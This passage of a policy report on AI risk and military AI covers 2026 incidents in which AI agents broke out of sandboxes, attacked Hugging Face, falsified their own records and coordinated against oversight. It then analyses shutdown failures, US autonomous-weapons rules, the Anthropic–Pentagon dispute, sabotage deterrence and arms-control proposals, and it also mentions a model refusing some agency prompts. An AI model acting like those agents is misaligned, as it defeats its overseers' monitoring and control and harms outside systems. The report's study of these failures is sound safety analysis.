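| OpenAI | Cyber classifiers, commercial instructions, automatic review | Sandbox, network limits, general security alerts | 9 days after agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Misuse classifiers and monitoring | Safety training, separate infrastructure | About 3 months after the earliest breach |
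| AISI | Developers' cyber classifiers, live monitoring of the test | Sandbox, general security alerts | 3 days after the first unsanctioned action |

OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a large difference. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99 per cent. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked. The company also says that the monitoring of models' reasoning and actions it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, reading a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable check.

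These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and METR's investigation did not cover them. An attack is also easier to detect when one already knows what to look for. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June staff had investigated an alert about these agents and let them continue. In September, after OpenAI had announced its new controls, another of its agents got around its internet access limits, which led to the pause in training described earlier. OpenAI did catch that agent and stop the training run.

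AI may also help make other AI safer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. If that result holds up, developers could repair known faults much faster, and frequent repairs keep a system's goals from drifting over many generations. But the automated researchers had a list of faults to work on, whereas OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were cooperating on such a scale. Mitigating a fault also doesn't necessarily remove it. In Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising stronger models, the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

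In a September 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic was judging its own product, less than two months after it discovered breaches that it had missed since April. The rating could still be right, because a model that occasionally attacks a system it takes for a simulation may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rating is weaker evidence about a model that Anthropic has not built yet.

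### Why these were not cases of runaway self-improvement

None of these agents was a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and during the period METR studied they never found a general way to do it. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart, but the predictions were wrong. A volunteer saw through the invented people in AISI's test.

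The agents also did not design or train better models. They could leave notes, tools and passwords for other agents, which made the group more capable without changing their underlying models. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left. This kind of progress depends on storage that the operators can erase and computers they can switch off.

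The research model's training came closer to the feared drift in goals. OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. People controlled the process and could stop it, but they discovered the trend only when they looked back after the attack. If AI systems ran the training and each round took days, such a problem could pass through several generations before anyone looked.

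The incidents give mixed support to the theory that AI systems will seek power. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, 66 showed a general interest in passwords or shared infrastructure, as the theory predicts. But many agents risked their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, which fits poorly with the idea that they would protect themselves first.

### What carries over to military systems

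Armed forces use similar models and tools. Claude has been part of Maven, and Pentagon staff have set up hundreds of thousands of agents on commercial models. Most of these agents do office work and have far less opportunity to cause harm than an agent in a hacking test. The closest military equivalent to the agents in those tests is one built for offensive cyber operations. A military that wanted such an agent would have to remove the same classifiers that were removed for the tests, because they are designed to block attacks. OpenAI's evidence that commercial safeguards work is therefore least reassuring for the most dangerous military uses.

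A military model trained to respect rules of engagement might stop where OpenAI's research model continued, but one trained mainly to win might treat breaking into computers as normal work. Difficult or impossible tasks led many of these agents to exceed their limits, and soldiers also get orders that they cannot carry out within the rules.

Military networks are often more isolated than the ones in these tests. An agent on a network with no internet connection cannot attack an outside company the way OpenAI's agents did. It could still attack other systems on the same network, and on a classified network those systems might hold intelligence or plans. OpenAI's sandbox also had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through a service the sandbox shared with other systems.

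Secrecy would make such an incident harder to discover. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what happened, and OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face had announced the attack. In a classified programme, operators might never hear that another team's agents had done the same thing, and outside investigators would find it harder to get the access METR had.

Enemies would also try to mislead military agents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents accepted work from strangers on a message board, and an enemy who got access to such a board could assign them work too. The victim of a military incident might be a rival state. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and the two companies compared stolen credentials to establish what had happened. A government that found American agents in its military networks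 would have much less reason to believe it was an accident, and might retaliate before anyone could show it was.

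## Who could stop a military AI system in use

In the incidents of 2026, people stopped the agents by ending tests that nobody depended on. Stopping a military system during a war would require four separate powers:

- to know what the system is doing;
- to order it to stop;
- to make the order take effect on every machine that runs it;
- to manage without it afterwards.

### How each power can fail in war

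People can lose track of a system that acts too quickly. If 1,000 armed drones each attacked every five minutes, and their operators took ten minutes to recognise a fault and order a halt, the drones would make 2,000 attacks in that time. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado aircraft for an enemy missile. The crew had the authority to hold fire but little time to check the identification. They shot the Tornado down, killing both airmen.

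An enemy can also hide what is happening from a system's operators. While Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, it replayed recordings of normal readings so that the operators would see nothing wrong. An AI system can do this without an enemy's involvement, as when some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records.

Authority to stop a system is of little use if nobody is sure who has it, or if the people who have it underestimate the danger. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents passing messages and let the tests continue. An enemy could also try to stop the system by forging an order to shut it down, or by faking signs of a malfunction so that the real commander gives that order.

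Even a genuine order may not reach every copy of the software. If it reaches each of 500 copies with a probability of 99 per cent, and the failures are independent, about five copies will keep running on average. The chance that all 500 stop is only

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 per cent. Designers could instead make each copy stop after 30 minutes unless it received a new permission to continue. Commanders would then not have to reach every copy, but half an hour of jamming would ground the whole force.

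Dependence can make the other three powers useless. If 20 people with Maven really can do the work of about 2,000 without it, they could do only about a hundredth of that work if Maven stopped, and the military could not quickly find another 1,980 people.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a probability $p$ that a system is faulty. A faulty system would do harm $H$ if it kept running, and switching it off would cost $L$. Switching it off is the better choice if

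$$p > \frac{L}{H}$$

With $H=100$ and $L=5$, a 5 per cent suspicion that the system is faulty is enough to justify shutting it down. If the force comes to rely on the system and $L$ rises to 60, the commander needs to be 60 per cent sure. If shutdown would mean losing the war, $L$ could exceed $H$, and the commander would leave the system on even when certain that it was faulty. Trained staff and a working substitute keep $L$ low, but they cost money and look wasteful in peacetime.

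### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

The directive sets out how autonomous weapons can be approved, so it does not require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack. A commander might release drones to attack any radar within a 20-kilometre square for one hour. Choosing the area, the time and the type of target could count as appropriate judgment, even if nobody reviewed the individual attacks.

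CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version of the policy also did not require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for keeping the old wording without clarifying it.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces can use them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon.

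The directive deals with lost communications by limiting what a weapon may do on its own. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Its controls must show its status clearly and include a procedure for switching functions off. But the directive only requires developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and gives no figure for what is acceptable.

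The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover an AI agent built for offensive hacking or a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader set of rules, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and requires all the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can correct the system when necessary.

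That definition covers knowing about a fault and correcting it, but not how quickly anyone must act or whether the force could manage in the meantime. The memorandum does call for several suppliers, which would make it easier to replace a faulty model, though this would help less if the other models had the same fault.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

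The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version was publicly known by early December. Tan (2026) warned in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements are compatible because the official was describing current systems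 and the doctrine describes possible future ones. But the official's assurance is stricter than the directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule against suppliers disabling military AI came three months after a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

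US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

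In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

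On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic to accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security, a label that stops defence contractors from using a company's products in military work. He also warned that he might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

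At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. When the war with Iran began the next day, US forces were still using Claude in Maven, although the government called Anthropic a risk.

Hegseth made the designation in March under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Lin suspended one designation that month and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had claimed that Anthropic might have a backdoor into deployed models. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such backdoor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government had also said in court that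 the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, citing the danger of judges managing how the military got "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that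 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Katsas's worry is reasonable, but Anthropic had no switch to shut Claude down. A model could still refuse an order because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Any developer's model might do the same, and testing would reveal that better than a dispute over contract terms.

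Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. No decision was publicly known by early December, so both rulings still stood.

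### Who should have the last word

The government's best argument is that in a democracy, an unelected supplier should not be able to veto military operations, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. A supplier that could switch off a military system would also be an obvious target for enemy spies and hackers. Amodei accepts part of this argument and has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

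Anthropic's best argument is that it knows the model better than its users do. It trained and tested Claude, and it may hear about a fault from one customer before another notices. Amodei told the Pentagon that he proposed limits because he knew how the models fail, not because he doubted the Pentagon's military expertise. This argument supports a ban on autonomous weapons more strongly than a ban on surveillance, because Anthropic objected to surveillance partly for what a reliable system would make possible. A developer's knowledge also has limits, since Anthropic took about three months to notice its own models' breaches.

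Developers could have a duty to report faults, while a public official decides whether to stop the system. A Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. But a company may hesitate to report a fault if it fears being treated like Anthropic, which says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

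### Testing a system that keeps changing

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before use, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Later changes must also be tested to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. Senior officials must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what they approved before.

The directive calls for extra tests when a mode, such as search, track or attack, is new or revised. This part of the process best suits a machine with a known list of modes. A model that learns could keep the same modes but change what it recognises as a missile launcher. A small change to the numbers inside a model can also greatly change its behaviour. Officials may therefore need to test a new version before they can tell whether it differs substantially from the old one.

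The Pentagon is trying to approve weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed in September. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Officials should issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. These rules are sensible for a radar that stays the same, but when a system changes itself, somebody first has to discover the change and work out whether it is dangerous.

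It is also unclear who will do this testing in future. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give it authority over operational tests. The organisation that wanted a weapon would then help judge whether the weapon was ready. Hegseth's own Autonomous Warfare Command is still a proposal, though *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines for setting it up.

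### A hypothetical update

In this invented example, the Pentagon approves a model in January to control drones that hunt for mobile missile launchers. The drones make 100 attacks a day, and about 1 per cent hit the wrong target. In March the model retrains itself on images from the war and gets better at finding launchers under camouflage nets. In April the fighting moves into farmland, where the model mistakes covered farm trucks for launchers, and 5 per cent of attacks hit the wrong target.

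The model's own reports would look excellent, because they would list every truck as a destroyed launcher, so an alarm based on those reports might never go off. Suppose analysts instead check 20 attacks a day, or 140 a week, against independent evidence. They would expect to find 1.4 wrong attacks a week at the old error rate and 7 at the new one. An alarm set to go off at five or more wrong attacks in a week would catch the change in the first week about 83 per cent of the time, and would go off in only 1.4 per cent of weeks with the January version. But the drones would already have made about 35 wrong attacks in that first week, instead of 7.

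| Person | What they probably know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | A few attacks looked odd | Switch off the drones they supervise |
| Commander | The analysts' count of wrong attacks | Ground the whole force |
| Pentagon reviewers | The test results from January | Require new tests and approval |
| Developer | Perhaps a similar fault in another customer's copy | Warn the government |

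The people in the table may not know that the model changed in March. The directive would require tests of the update, but only if somebody knew about it. The June memorandum's rule on modifications would not apply, because it covers changes made by companies and adversaries, not those a system makes to itself. The memorandum's general requirement that systems be controllable would apply, but somebody would have to notice the problem first. A simple precaution would be to block every update until a person had approved it.

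If the commander grounds the drones, the force loses 100 attacks a day and the enemy's launchers keep firing. If engineers have kept the January version, the commander can restore it and lose only the improvement made in March. The old version becomes less useful over time as the enemy adapts. After a year of self-improvement, going back to January's model might be almost as bad as having no model.

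### China and Britain

China addressed shutdown in papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022. It described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout their task, nobody can terminate them, they kill indiscriminately, and they "evolve" by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature could cover the March update in the example. But a weapon apparently needs all five features to count as unacceptable, so a highly autonomous one with an off switch could still be allowed. The papers state diplomatic positions and don't show what orders Chinese units have. The June memorandum claims, without giving evidence, that US competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

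Britain's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the policy, like the American standard, does not require a person to approve each attack.

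## Proposals to restrain the race

National weapons rules govern how armed forces use AI, but they do little to slow the development of more powerful systems. Proposals that address the race itself range from threatening to sabotage a rival's project to winning the race and then offering everyone else a settlement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, because each expects rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, which removes the reward for racing. They think that this standoff already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage, and that governments mainly have to recognise it.

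A state that feared a rival's project could go through five steps:

1. Its spies find out what the project is doing, for instance by hacking the phones or workplace messages of the staff.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may blame a bug.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons.
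4. It bombs the data centre or the power station.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still recruit insiders or sabotage the construction.

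Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to find its rival's project first. Proponents argue that large data centres are visible from space, and that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. This works better against a slow project than a fast one. If spies had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering what a project was doing, they would discover a two-year project 92 per cent of the time but a six-month project only 47 per cent of the time. Deterrence would therefore be weakest during an intelligence explosion, when it would be most needed.

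It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. But automation is gradual, and the 26 per cent of research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" already falls between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project too dangerous. The most alarmed government, which might be wrong, would then set the limit for everyone.

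One proposal to prevent escalation is for governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, develop more cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would make an attack easier to interpret and less deadly, but the victim might still not accept it. A RAND researcher also doubted that either superpower could destroy the other's many AI sites without nuclear weapons.

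Sabotage may also achieve less than its advocates hope. A developer with backup copies could resume work after repairs, and secretly corrupting a model's training might produce a system that still worked but was harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use the time to develop better ways of checking on one another.

### A moratorium

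In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans took a similar view, and report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. The Statement does not explain who would judge whether a consensus existed or how anyone would enforce the ban.

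The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium in one country would give China an enormous advantage, citing the Alibaba chief executive's plans for superintelligence. This objection applies to one country stopping alone but not to the joint pause that Roussel and colleagues defend.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published more detailed plans. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work, and then to use it. In November 2025 Scher and other MIRI researchers published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than $10^{24}$ calculations, a limit that GPT-4 exceeded about 20 times over,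 by Epoch AI's estimate. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to move them to monitored sites.

The treaty would restrain the race by limiting the supply of computing power, which inspectors can measure. A site with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot such a building and its power lines. But 16 H100s use only about 22 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles, and would fit in a cupboard.

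For small groups of chips, inspectors would have to rely on records and on the chips themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to keep chips away from terrorists, and these could also help to enforce a treaty. Sellers could be required to hold a licence that names the buyer of every chip, and owners to report each resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that the chips were still in place. A chip could also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known locations, and stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such features would not be perfectly secure.

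Arms inspectors have solved similar problems before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who recount this case, point out that nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but cannot yet examine a model and prove to a sceptical government that it is harmless.

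Better algorithms are the hardest part to control. If an H100 manages about $4\times10^{14}$ calculations a second in training, a hidden group of 16 would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times4\times10^{14}}\approx 1.6\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}$$

or about five years to reach the treaty's limit. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the older estimate used earlier. After three years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. After ten years, they would need less than an hour. Inspectors might find exactly the same number of chips as before, and the limit would no longer mean much.

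MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Such research is hard to detect, because a researcher can keep an idea in their head or write it on a sheet of paper. But researchers have to test most ideas, and experiments use a large share of AI companies' computing power. Limits on chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, though nobody knows by how much.

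Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because states will break a treaty that nobody enforces. Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that a treaty needs enforcement, and wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both MAIM and his proposal could therefore lead to an attack on a data centre. Under a treaty, the attacker could at least cite a limit that the other side had accepted, whereas under MAIM it would have to rely on its own judgement.

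### Slowing by agreement

Other people want to slow AI development without stopping it. The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" both took this approach. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

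Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, but they could check whether a company was keeping to a limit agreed with its rivals. Even willing companies may find it difficult to reach such an agreement, because US antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products. The companies would probably need government support.

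Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. If an auditor found a dangerous fault that the company had missed, the company could still carry on.

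Slowing down also lets rivals catch up. If a leader is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $k$ of its normal speed while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts

$$\frac{L}{1-k}\text{ months}$$

Senator Cruz put the American lead over China at about six months. If the United States stopped development while China continued at its current pace, the lead would be gone in six months. If the United States slowed to half speed, the lead would last a year, and at 80 per cent of normal speed it would last two and a half years. A modest slowdown is therefore much safer for the leader than a full stop.

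The formula assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. A follower that mostly copies published research and released models would slow down with the leader, so the lead would last longer. A rival with plenty of its own ideas and computing power would not slow down, and Roussel and colleagues find that such a state may race because the leader has paused. An agreement among American companies could give safety work some time, but a longer slowdown would need China to take part.

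### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

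The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would reduce the danger of a misunderstanding but would not slow the race. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the China specialist Paul Triolo, who thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

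People also can't use a channel to warn of an incident they haven't discovered. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network instead, China could have found the intrusion long before the US government knew about it. Even then, a quick and honest answer to a Chinese question might prevent retaliation.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help both countries find dangerous faults, but it might also reveal what each side's models can do, which gives both a reason to limit what they share.

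The White House said the next exchange between the U.S. and China would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments later set the date for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). The article appeared before that date, so it does not confirm that the meeting took place.

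Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than their countries' 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was vaguer, with Xi saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

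Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have also not said what counts as a "major" action or as involvement. A commander who approved a thousand targets with one click would be involved, as would one who examined each target. A drone that waits for human approval may also look identical to one that does not, because the difference can be a single software setting.

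Bessent kept the understanding separate from the race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could also interrupt the safety discussions.

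### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly under a treaty on conventional weapons that can cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Many favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the most important weapons.

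Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding arms control on AI, because negotiations are slow and the technology changes quickly. Even nuclear arms control is in trouble, with New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, having expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of fixed limits. The US–China incident channel is one example.

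A treaty on autonomous weapons could save lives even if superintelligence never arrives. But it would do little to stop a race to build superintelligence, because that race would take place in data centres.

### Winning first

Advocates of winning the race do not think any of these agreements can be trusted until one side is clearly ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large American lead would make the race safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months on the problem if its AI behaved strangely, while a country only two months ahead could not stop without risking its lead. A large lead would also let the United States offer China a settlement from a position of strength.

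In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use powerful AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. He compared this to "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. His 2026 essay puts much more weight on slowing down, but the two essays are compatible if a lead allows democracies to slow down.

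Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", although he also welcomed "joint guardrails" with China. Bessent added that the best protection against cyberattacks by Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That is a good reason to have strong defensive AI, but such protection does not require a lead large enough to dominate China.

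Trying to build superintelligence first can restrain the race only after one side has won, and until then it gives every rival a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait passively for an American superintelligence project to succeed. They imagine such a project in a desert compound that satellites could easily watch, with a research staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals.

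The offer to share the benefits has the same weakness as any promise by a rising power. In the earlier illustration of preventive war, a state expected a victorious rival to leave it a tenth of everything they disputed, while war would leave it 0.3. If the rival promised a share of 0.3 and the state believed it, there would be no reason to fight. But if the state thought the promise only 50 per cent likely to hold, the offer would have to be 0.5:

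$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.1=0.3$$

The other side already has half, so the winner would have to offer it that much just to avoid a war. A settlement reached before the race is decided would be easier to believe, because both sides could still punish a broken promise.

The strategy also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. A two-year lead would give it more time to learn how to do this, but only if its government was willing to stop while ahead.

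### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What others could verify | Main temptation to cheat | If superintelligence is slow or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | What spies or inspectors find at data centres | Hide the project or scatter it across many sites | States might attack harmless projects |
| Moratorium | Chips, power and large data centres, but not algorithms | Train in secret while others stop | A ban on superintelligence alone costs little, but limits on training would block useful AI |
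| Slower development | Whatever evaluators see inside companies | Speed up when a rival gets close | Some benefits of AI arrive later |
| Talks between states | Little so far, beyond what each side reports | Hide embarrassing incidents or remove human approval in war | Still useful for accidents and existing weapons |
| Winning first | Nothing until a settlement, then whether the winner keeps its word | Break the promise to share | Ordinary AI improves, but rivals may have armed themselves for nothing |

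The temptation to cheat on a moratorium would be greatest if everyone else complied, since a secret project would then have no competitors. By contrast, the incident channel could work between states that trust each other very little, because each government usually gains from warning the other that an attack was an accident.

If superintelligence is possible but decades away, restraint would have to last for decades. Limits on chips would become less effective as algorithms improved, and each new government would have to decide whether to keep its predecessor's promises. States would also have more time to develop better inspection methods, and less reason to risk a war over a lead of a few months.

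Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible weakens the case for racing, but it also makes governments less willing to accept the restrictions a pause would require. A state that thinks superintelligence is impossible might readily sign a ban on it, but would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or give up models as capable as GPT-4.
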